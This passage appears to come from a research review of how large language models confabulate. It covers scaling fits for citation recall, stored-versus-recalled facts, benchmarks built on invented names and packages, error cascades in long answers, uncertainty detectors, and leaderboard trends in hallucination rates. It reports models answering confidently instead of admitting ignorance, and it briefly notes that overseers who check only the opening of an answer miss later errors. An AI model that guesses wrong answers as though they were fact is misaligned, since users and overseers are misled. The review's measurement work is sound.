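| Statement by Smith and colleagues | 50 trillion |
| Published coefficients | 33 trillion |
| Same slope, starting from DeepSeek V4 Pro's actual 0.43 | 76 trillion |
| Separate fit that scores only whether the title is real | 3.9 trillion |

The last figure is for an easier task, since a reference with a real title counts as correct even if its other details are wrong. A model might therefore need only a few trillion parameters to list mostly real papers on the rarest topic, but far more to get their details right. All four figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the fit has 405 billion parameters and even 33 trillion is about 80 times that.

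### Weaknesses of the reference study

The study is correlational. Smith and colleagues didn't train any models and couldn't inspect the training text, so they couldn't vary a topic's frequency while holding everything else constant. The number of works on a topic also affects how many relevant references a model can choose from. A model asked about energy can choose ten classics from millions of works, but ten relevant references on rural school dropout would be nearly a third of everything OpenAlex lists on the topic. A low score on such a topic doesn't necessarily mean the model invented references, because a real paper on school dropout in general may lose marks for relevance. But topic frequency still mattered in the fit that scored only titles, so relevance can't explain the whole effect.

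The coefficients also may not apply to other kinds of facts, such as birthdays or court rulings, because references follow a fixed format and recur in other papers' bibliographies. The prompt asked for a list and nothing else, which discouraged models from saying that they knew of no such papers. The scores therefore measure what models can recall when pressed for an answer, and give no credit to a model that would normally admit ignorance.

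Seven of the 38 models are closed, including some of the most capable. The formula can't be tested on these seven because their developers don't publish parameter counts.

Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other authors checked its accuracy without using his ratings. SourceVerify agreed with the human reviewers in 94% of 301 ratings. All 17 disagreements concerned real papers that it had failed to confirm, so its errors in this sample would make models look slightly worse than they are. Others can repeat the analysis using the published data.

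### A second set of measurements

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reached a similar result with different facts. Li tested 201 models on facts such as the founding years of museums and the research fields of little-known computer scientists, using about 1,300 questions sorted into seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. The gain was 7 points on the most familiar tier, 30 on the fourth and only 2 on the rarest, where no model got more than 28% right.

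This pattern is neat partly because of how Li sorted the questions. Li assigned them to tiers by checking which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, so some relationship between model size and tier was bound to appear. The comparison over time is less affected by this problem.

Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of the same size, newer ones gained 0.13 points a month on obscure facts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Better training has evidently made models of a given size much better at reasoning without adding much to their knowledge of obscure facts. So a model that becomes more capable without getting larger may have nearly as many gaps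 in its knowledge as before.

A gap in a model's knowledge doesn't always lead to a confabulation. On the three rarest tiers, the hallucination rate was 89–97% for Google's smaller Gemma models but 3–28% for Anthropic's Claude models, which mostly declined to answer. Model size affects the number of gaps, but these differences between developers probably result more from later training.

Li's results also show that facts about well-known subjects can be obscure. For the most prominent entities, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding or opening years. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge, but few mention the year it opened. A user who sees that a model knows a subject well may therefore be wrong to trust it on the details.

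### Real papers with wrong details

Wrong details also affect how much work it takes to check a reference. Smith and colleagues report how many references SourceVerify fully verified and how many it couldn't verify at all. It partly verified the rest.

| | Fully verified | In between | Unverified | In between, as a share of all not fully verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 30% | 28% | 42% | 40% |
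| Llama 70B | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| Llama 405B | 72% | 15% | 13% | 54% |

Both kinds of doubtful reference become less common as the models grow, but the in-between kind makes up a larger share of those that remain. Many in-between references are real papers with a wrong year, journal or co-author. An overseer who searches for an invented title usually finds nothing, but a search for one of these papers finds it, so the overseer has to compare every detail to notice the mistake. The in-between group also includes references that SourceVerify left for a human to judge, and reviewers couldn't confirm that 52 of the 66 they rated were real.

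*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that as a paper's citation count rises, models first get its title and first author right. Co-authors and journal names become accurate only above about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stay unreliable even for highly cited papers. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4.1 reproduced computer science references almost word for word above about 1,000 citations. Some of the errors that are hardest to notice, such as wrong page numbers, rarely do much harm. A wrong year or co-author is more likely to mislead someone.

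*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) used training data that the researchers fully controlled, and found that larger models hallucinated less but that their hallucinations were harder to detect.

### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

The estimates in trillions of parameters assume that a wrong answer means the model lacks the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this assumption on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage that precedes the fact in the article and asking it to supply the missing part. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two that followed the order of the original text and two that reversed it.

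By this test, the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones.

Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, and failures to recall stored facts made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

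The definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall. A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as recalling the fact only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 75% of the time. The passage may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. But the definitions are the same for rare and popular facts, so they don't obviously explain why the gap is so much wider for rare ones.

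Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models designed for reasoning had stored but couldn't recall directly. For facts they hadn't stored, the figure was at most 20%. In Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning improved recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning lets models produce answers they otherwise almost never give, even when the question needs no chain of logic. If so, some errors on rare facts could be removed without adding parameters.

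This remedy seems to have limits. In Li's tests, reasoning helped most on moderately obscure facts and not at all on the rarest tier. Two of the three Qwen models that Smith and colleagues tested produced worse references with reasoning than without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.63, against 0.75 for V3, a model of the same size that doesn't reason first. Reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never stored, and the most likely explanation is that even the least-viewed Wikipedia pages are fairly well represented in training text, whereas Li's rarest tier includes researchers with only 10 to 50 citations.

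Reasoning can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false. They improved accuracy by favouring chains of reasoning that contained no invented facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, models don't reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, but that reinforcement learning can improve this.

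Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked inside models with up to 14 billion parameters for answers the models had failed to give. In a substantial fraction of failures, they could decode the start of the right answer from the middle layers, although the model then output a different word. When they strengthened the right answer at the last step, most of the models produced the correct first token (a word or part of one) in the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so a decodable first token doesn't show that a model can produce the whole fact.

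A stored fact may be useful for checking even when a model fails to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at answering reversed questions than direct ones, but no worse on reversed questions when they could pick the answer from a list. A second model trained on the same text might therefore recognise a correct answer that the first had stored but failed to produce, if that answer is among the options.

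## Comparisons of small and large models on invented names and in long answers

A test on rare facts needs an answer key, which is hardest to compile for the rarest facts. Even SourceVerify failed to confirm some real papers. Questions about things that don't exist avoid this problem. If a tester makes up a species or a software package, any reply that describes it is false, and the only right response is to decline or say that it doesn't exist.

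No model can know the answer to a question about an invented name, so accuracy is zero and the share of wrong answers equals the hallucination rate. These tests therefore measure only how often a model guesses. A larger model's extra knowledge can help only indirectly, by making it easier to notice that a name is unfamiliar.

### Sixty thousand things that do not exist

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 invented concepts out of real ones. They made new terms by joining parts of real words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, conferences and creative works, they attached a specific name to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 28% that appeared there. A concept missing from Dolma could still be real, but a web search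 flagged only 4.6% of a sample as real, and excluding those hardly changed the results.

Some questions are about whether an invented concept exists, while others presuppose that it does, such as what it means, when it began or where it happened. The table shows how often a model treated an invented concept as real, averaged over terms and named entities.

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked for its meaning, date or place |
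|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8% | 26% |

Fabrication fell steadily in the Qwen3 family up to 14 billion parameters, then rose again. On questions worded as if the concept existed, the 32-billion-parameter model did almost as badly as the smallest one. The larger Llama model fabricated more than three times as often as the smaller one on the same questions, but the two come from different releases, so their training may differ as well as their size. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than the version before it.

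A model can also have a low fabrication rate because it declines to answer too readily. Jung and Gonen found that the models that declined most often when asked about invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more often when asked about common real ones. Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical model, fabricated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, against 90% for a general model of the same family and size. SaulLM, a legal model, fabricated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, against 64% for the general model it was compared with.

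Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. They compared how often eight models declined questions about invented concepts, real concepts that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and real concepts that appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, the rate of declining on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare concepts, but at only 0.31 with the rate on common ones.

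This is good evidence that models decline to answer in much the same way in the first two cases. It doesn't show that their error rates are the same, because an answer about a rare but real concept may be right. Smith and colleagues' recall formula predicts that larger models will answer more questions about such concepts correctly, and a test that uses only invented concepts can't measure that improvement.

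Declining to answer doesn't guarantee a truthful reply either. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had declined, and 11 of them contained false claims about something related. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen3 8B correctly doubted that it had happened, but then falsely claimed that a train derailment had briefly grounded a Delta plane.

### Impossible programs and invented packages

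For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that each contain a trap, and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some requests ask for something that a theorem proves impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Many others name a plausible package or feature that has never existed. One asks for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Most of the remaining traps are easier to spot, such as misspelled names.

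| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible invented entities | npm and Rust packages only | Misspellings and similar traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
| 14–32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% | 10% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% | 13% |

Larger models fabricated less on both main kinds of request, but the rate fell much faster for theoretical impossibilities than for invented entities. If people made equal numbers of each kind of request, invented entities would account for 51% of the smallest models' fabrications and 66% of the largest models'. A likely reason is that textbooks repeatedly state that certain programs are impossible, whereas no document states that a package called dotenv-vault-lite doesn't exist. A model can only infer this from the name's absence from its training data, and a real package that appears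 there once or twice may be hard to distinguish from an invented one.

The comparison between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B is cleaner, because these OpenAI models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The larger one fabricated less on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but not on invented entities (80% against 79%). MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, is the exception among the large models, with a fabrication rate of 31% on invented entities. It reasons at great length before answering, and on 28 of 361 prompts it reached its output limit without answering.

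There are only five large models, and the trend for invented entities falls just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.059). Dasu and colleagues also ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in compressed form and the larger ones at full precision. If compression made the smaller models worse, the true benefit of size would be even smaller.

Fabrications about invented entities persist in large models, but they are easier to catch than fabrications about theoretical impossibilities, which decline fastest with model size. Of the fabrications about invented entities, 77% would fail when a programmer tried to install, import or call the invented item. (An attacker can defeat this safeguard by registering the invented name and putting malicious code there, which is known as slopsquatting.) Of the fabrications about theoretical impossibilities, 80% would compile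 and run, and the only sign of error would be a false claim in a comment or explanation.

Stronger models also added caveats to their fabrications more often. In the three models that fabricated least, 29% of fabrications came with a caveat, compared with 4% in the two oldest. The labels behind these figures are rough, since the automatic judge and a human agreed on only 67% of them.

### Why frontier models did so well on invented species

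Results from microbiology look far more favourable. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 200 invented bacterial names, ranging from "Amber Field" to "Mycobacterium ferrum", which combines a real genus with a made-up species. According to the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Score Calculation*, frontier models fabricated in 0–0.5% of cases and the weakest in about 65%.

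These percentages count a milder error than fabricating a description. Münch and colleagues asked the models only to rate their own knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the name wasn't real. The figures of under 1% and about 65% cover only claims of moderate or extensive knowledge. When the researchers also counted claims of limited knowledge, the range was 0.5% to 92%, with GPT-5 at 2.5% and Grok 4 at 4%.

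Model generation and training account for part of this spread. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, performed worst. But GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap member of its family, performed best, beating GPT-5 by four names out of 200. GPT-4o, a much larger model from an earlier generation, still produced claims of knowledge about a moderate number of invented species. As with Li's obscure facts, later training seems to matter more here than size.

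Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the same model can do well on one test and badly on another. Münch and colleagues rank gpt-oss-120b among the best open models on invented species, yet in the code study it accepted every invented npm and Rust package. In PhantomBench, gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning setting wrongly confirmed only 4–5% of invented concepts when asked whether they existed, but supplied an answer for 73–80% when asked where they were found or took place.

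The form of the question is therefore the best explanation. The species prompt gives the model the option of saying that it has no information, whereas a programmer who asks for help with a package implies that the package exists. Smaller changes in wording also affect the results. Llama 3 8B claimed to know 97.5% of the invented species when the prompt was a single line that allowed "NA", and 74% when the prompt also defined each answer. In the code study, requests presented as examples for internal documentation led to fabrication 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language.

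A plausible name probably also makes fabrication more likely. Models caught 86% of misspelled package names but fabricated on 94% of requests that named an invented npm package. Jung and Gonen likewise found that models fabricated more about names that looked more natural, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

All these tests plant a false name, which most users don't do. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) instead gave five recent models about 40,000 ordinary programming questions each and checked every package they mentioned against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist. DeepSeek V3.2's rate was 4.8%, although it had accepted every planted npm and Rust package in the code study. A high acceptance rate for planted names is therefore a poor guide to how often a model makes up names unprompted.

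Churilov took the questions from a study of 2024 models, in which invented packages made up 5.2% of mentions for commercial models on average, 3.6% for the best commercial model and 21.7% for open models. By this measure, the one open model in the new group has caught up with the commercial ones, but the best rate has not improved. The more capable model did not always do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer packages than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

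### Errors at the start and end of an answer

Long answers, such as biographies and reports, contain many claims, and each one follows text that may already contain errors. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had open models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters write such answers, and used Claude with web search to judge whether each claim was supported.

For each model, Chakrabarti fitted a curve to the chance that a claim is unsupported, running from the start of the answer to the end. Two measures come from this curve. The "initial gap" is the error rate at the start, and "degradation" is the rise from start to end as a share of the starting rate:

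error rate at the end = error rate at the start × (1 + degradation)

The next table applies this formula to the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of open-ended prompts. The last column, calculated from the same fitted curve, gives the factor by which the odds of an error (unsupported claims divided by supported ones) change over the answer.

| Parameters | Start | End | Rise in points | Degradation | Odds multiplied by |
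|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 72% | 9 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 57% | 19 | 49% | 2.1 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49% | 23 | 87% | 2.7 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 42% | 20 | 97% | 2.7 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34% | 15 | 82% | 2.2 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28% | 17 | 153% | 3.1 |

Each model makes fewer errors than the next smaller one at both the start and the end of the answer, and the largest model's highest error rate, 28%, is far below the smallest model's lowest, 63%. The title's claim that reliability scales inversely therefore doesn't hold for these figures in the ordinary sense of "reliability".

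The claim depends on degradation, the relative increase in a model's error rate, which has a lower ceiling for weak models because an error rate can't exceed 100%. An error rate that starts at 63% can't rise by more than 59%, while one that starts at 11% could rise by 800%. The ceiling also affects Chakrabarti's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation between the models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters on biographies. The smaller model was wrong about 90% of the time from the start, so its degradation could not have exceeded about 11%.

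Comparing odds, which have no such ceiling, supports a weaker version of the claim. Over the course of an answer, the odds of an error triple for the largest model and rise by half for the smallest, though most of this difference is already present at 4 billion parameters. If claims are evenly spread, about 61% of the largest model's errors fall in the second half of its answers, compared with 52% for the smallest. An overseer who checks only the opening paragraph would therefore underestimate the largest model's error rate but get the smallest model's roughly right.

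The larger models' advantage was less consistent on other prompts. On WildHallucinations, which uses subjects from real conversations with chatbots, the 32-billion model's error rate reached about 85% by the end of an answer, close to the smallest model's 92%, while the 14-billion model's reached about 70%. The 14-billion model also had a lower error rate than the 32-billion model by the end of biographies, at roughly 36% against 46%. These estimates are imprecise because the WildHallucinations set covers only 48 subjects and the biography set only 64 people.

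### Does one error lead to another?

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists three hypotheses for why error rates could rise within an answer: early errors cause later ones, accuracy becomes harder to maintain as the text grows, or the model uses its most reliable information first and then runs out. The third could produce Chakrabarti's pattern without early errors causing later ones, because a model with almost no information about a subject would have a high error rate from the first sentence.

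Chakrabarti favours the first explanation and compares claims that follow a supported claim with those that follow an unsupported one. The figures below cover only answers with both kinds, which excludes subjects that a model got entirely wrong.

| Parameters | Next claim wrong after a supported claim | Next claim wrong after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
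| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The paper's subtitle, *Hallucinations Snowball Faster in Bigger Language Models*, is based on the rising ratio. But the gap between the two columns stays at 20 or 21 points from 1.7 billion parameters upward. Larger models also recover from errors more often. After an unsupported claim, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was supported half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for the smallest model.

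Errors can also cluster without causing one another. Two neighbouring sentences about the same obscure episode in someone's life may both be wrong because the model has no information about the episode. To go beyond correlation, Chakrabarti altered the models' choice of words while they were writing, using a larger model as a reference. For each candidate word x,

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the probability that the writing model gives the word and p_O is the probability that the reference model gives it. If the first gives "1912" a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.05, δ is about 2.3. The average of δ² over the candidates then splits into two parts:

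average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The average of δ measures how far the writing model departs from the reference overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the candidate words. Between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, both parts shrank, but risk's share of the total grew from 31% to 49%.

The intervention reduced the variance while keeping the average fixed, so the model chose words with unusually large disagreement less often. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% in six models. The answers were no shorter and contained about as many claims. Increasing the variance didn't help in the four models where this comparison worked properly, so the drop in unsupported claims wasn't simply an effect of disturbing the text. The percentages are upper limits because Chakrabarti chose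 the best setting for each model after seeing the results.

In a second experiment, the intervention applied only to the words between an error and the next claim, and it prevented 21–60% of the errors that had followed. This evidence is weaker because Chakrabarti had selected answers in which the next claim was wrong, so any change to the text could only improve the score, and didn't compare the intervention with a harmless change. The first error also stayed in place. The experiment therefore shows that many later errors are avoidable, but not that the first error caused them.

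### Detectors that look for uncertainty

Many automatic detectors look for signs that a model is unsure. One of the best known, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all the answers agree, the score is zero. Chakrabarti adapted the method to single claims by taking 25 answers to the same prompt and sorting them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

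The table separates the first error in a run from the errors that directly follow it.

| Parameters | Score on first errors | Score on follow-on errors | Follow-on errors as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 86% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 79% |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 75% |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 69% |

At every model size, the detector's score was 28–34% lower on follow-on errors than on the other kind. Scores on both kinds fell as models grew, so a detector with a fixed threshold would flag a smaller share of the larger models' errors. But follow-on errors, which are harder to detect, made up a smaller share of errors in larger models.

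Chakrabarti doesn't report the scores on supported claims, so it's unclear whether detection gets harder with model size. If those scores fell just as much, a lower threshold would restore the detector's performance. The reported scores also stop at 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how detectable the 32-billion-parameter model's errors are.

A follow-on error may score low even when the model is not confident, because later claims are often details that most of the other 25 answers may not mention. A score of 0.167 is about what the formula gives when one answer contradicts the claim and the other 24 neither support nor contradict it. In that case, the detector would be missing errors because too few answers address the claim.

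A separate measurement doesn't have this problem. Chakrabarti tracked the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is high when many words seem about equally likely. The entropy jumped at the start of the first unsupported claim and lost half of that rise in less than one token. The disagreement with the reference model took about three to five tokens to lose half of its rise. In fluent text, the next word is easy to predict even when the statement is false.

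The reference model gave a steadier signal. A marker based on its disagreement with the writing model ranked unsupported text above supported text 68–71% of the time, against 50% by chance, and worked about equally well for all four sizes of writing model, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. But the reference model had 14 billion parameters, more than any model it checked, and a developer's most capable model has no stronger one to serve as its reference.

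## Benchmark scores over time

Size is only one reason models have become more capable. Benchmark records compare successive models on the same questions, whatever made the later ones better, so they test more directly whether more capable models confabulate less. The benchmarks in this section don't allow web search, so they measure recall from memory.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, each with one undisputed answer, and its writers kept only questions that GPT-4 models had got wrong at least once. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and 61% incorrectly, and declined 1%. In February 2025 OpenAI reported 62.5% correct for GPT-4.5.

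Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong and many of its questions overlapped, so Google researchers published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA Verified, in September 2025. Two months later, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72% of them correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures count only right answers, so they don't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

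### The questions in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience has been the most useful record since November 2025, because it gives both accuracy and hallucination rate for more than 200 models and settings. A program built on GPT-5 wrote its questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources. They span 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages, and wanted questions that only an expert could answer. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

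The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. GPT-4o declined only 1% of SimpleQA's questions but gave no answer or a partial one to 31% of this benchmark's. But most models still guessed often. Of the 36 that Jackson and colleagues first tested, all but one attempted at least 65% of the questions.

The grading rules are strict in places. One question asks which version of NumPy, a programming library, introduced a certain feature. The reference answer is 1.5.0, and the rules count "1.5" as incorrect. A few of the wrong answers are therefore incomplete rather than made up. The rules are lenient when a model says it doesn't know and then offers two possible names, which they count as not attempting the question.

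### The best scores since November 2025

In November 2025 only three models had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) above zero, but the best score has risen quickly since then. The table combines launch figures with those from later versions of the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues set up. Most of the wrong-answer shares are accuracy minus net score.

| Date of figures | Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
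|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 48% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% | 16 | 91% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 33 | 50% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 65% or less | 22% or less | 44 | 64% or less |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | about 73% |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 67 | about 57% |

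Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on its release in November 2025, although the score of 16 dates from March. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was at most 65%, because the September leaderboard lists the three most accurate entries, all Claude models, and the third had 65%.

The net score improved much more steadily than the wrong-answer share. Gemini 3 Pro overtook Claude 4.1 Opus despite giving more wrong answers, because its share of right answers was 20 points higher. The best net score rose by 11 points between March, when Gemini 3.1 Pro led, and September, when Fable 5.1 led, but Fable 5.1 was wrong slightly more often. Its gain came from questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had declined or answered only in part. A rising net score doesn't always mean less confabulation.

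Small differences in the table mean little because the grading model has changed twice. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a switch from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026 and another to GPT-5.6 Luna in August. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were each 39% accurate at launch and 41% in March. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, the news site The Decoder gave it a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55%, which imply an accuracy of about 61%. The September leaderboard lists its accuracy as 65%. Regrading may not explain all of these changes, but they suggest an uncertainty of a few points, which is small compared with a rise from 5 to 44.

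The Claude Fable entries also measure more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that 9% of the questions in Fable 5's test went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the entries for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 include a fallback too. The leaderboard has had at least one mistake. In March it listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which is impossible for a model with an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 5.

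### GPT-5 and Fable 5.2

GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 show how the measures can disagree. At launch, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore failed to get 61% of the questions right, and gave a wrong answer to 81% of those:

0.61 × 0.81 = 0.49

So GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions. For Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis gives an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it was wrong on about 12%. It failed to get 21% right, and its hallucination rate is therefore

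0.12 / 0.21 = 0.57

Rounding in the published scores allows anything from 51% to 63%.

On these questions, wrong answers fell by three-quarters, from 49% for GPT-5 to 12% for Fable 5.2, while the hallucination rate fell by less than a third. When Fable 5.2 can't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time, despite being told to admit ignorance.

Most of the improvement comes from better knowledge rather than less guessing. If Fable 5.2 had GPT-5's hallucination rate, it would be wrong on 17% of questions (0.21 × 0.81), so knowledge alone would account for 32 of the 37 points. If GPT-5 had Fable 5.2's hallucination rate instead, it would be wrong on 35%, which leaves 23 points for knowledge. Both figures probably understate the gain in knowledge, because the scores come from two versions of the test and the newer one has fewer easy questions.

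Two versions of Gemini 4, called Argon and Carbon, have a hallucination rate of only 4%. They therefore get at most about 4% of all questions wrong, which is no more than a third of Fable 5.2's share before rounding. They also give fewer right answers than Fable 5.2, perhaps because they know less. The three best net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them is 64. Since Argon and Carbon give so few wrong answers but didn't beat that score, neither can have got more than about 66% of the questions right.

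Which of these models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer counted double, Fable 5.2 would drop from 67 to 55, while a Gemini 4 model would lose at most about four points. A lawyer checking citations might well prefer the Gemini model, and someone collecting ideas to follow up might prefer Fable.

Very small models still reach low hallucination rates, as LFM3-1.7B does. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%.

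### Successive models from three developers

The best scores come from different developers, so they reflect both progress over time and differences in how companies train their models. The next table tracks each developer's models separately. Its figures come from the March leaderboard, except those for GPT-5.5, which are from April. All these models were tested on the same 6,000 questions.

| Developer | Model | Year | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
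|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August version) | 2024 | 24% | 45% | 59% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 2025 | 38% | 54% | 87% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2025 | 41% | 49% | 82% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 28% | 28% | 39% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 32% | 32% | 47% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 40% | 28% | 46% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 39% | 53% | 87% |
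| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% |

The share of these questions that OpenAI's models answered wrongly rose before it fell. o3 answered far more of them correctly than GPT-4o but also gave more wrong answers, because it almost never declined to answer. GPT-5 was still wrong slightly more often than GPT-4o. The hypothesis that confabulation shrinks fails for that period of about a year but holds afterwards, since GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra on no more than 22%.

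Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 answered 12 percentage points more questions correctly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its share of wrong answers was the same to the nearest point. The additional correct answers replaced abstentions and partial answers. Its hallucination rate still rose from 39% to 46%, because the rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Sonnet 4.6 had fewer of those. The rate is therefore an imperfect measure of a model's tendency to guess.

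Google's models improved in two steps. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 17 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its hallucination rate was about the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro then cut wrong answers from 40% to 22%, while accuracy fell by less than one point, so nearly all the answers that disappeared were wrong.

### Knowledge and guessing as separate traits

Models with the same accuracy can have very different hallucination rates, so knowing more doesn't by itself make a model decline to answer when it doesn't know. On the March leaderboard, Grok 3 mini and gpt-oss-20B each got about 15% right, with hallucination rates of 25% and 94%. GLM-4.6 and its successor GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z AI, each got 27% right, with rates of 95% and 34%. Grok 3 mini was wrong on only 21% of all questions, a smaller share than Fable 5.1 in September, though Fable 5.1 got more than four times as many right.

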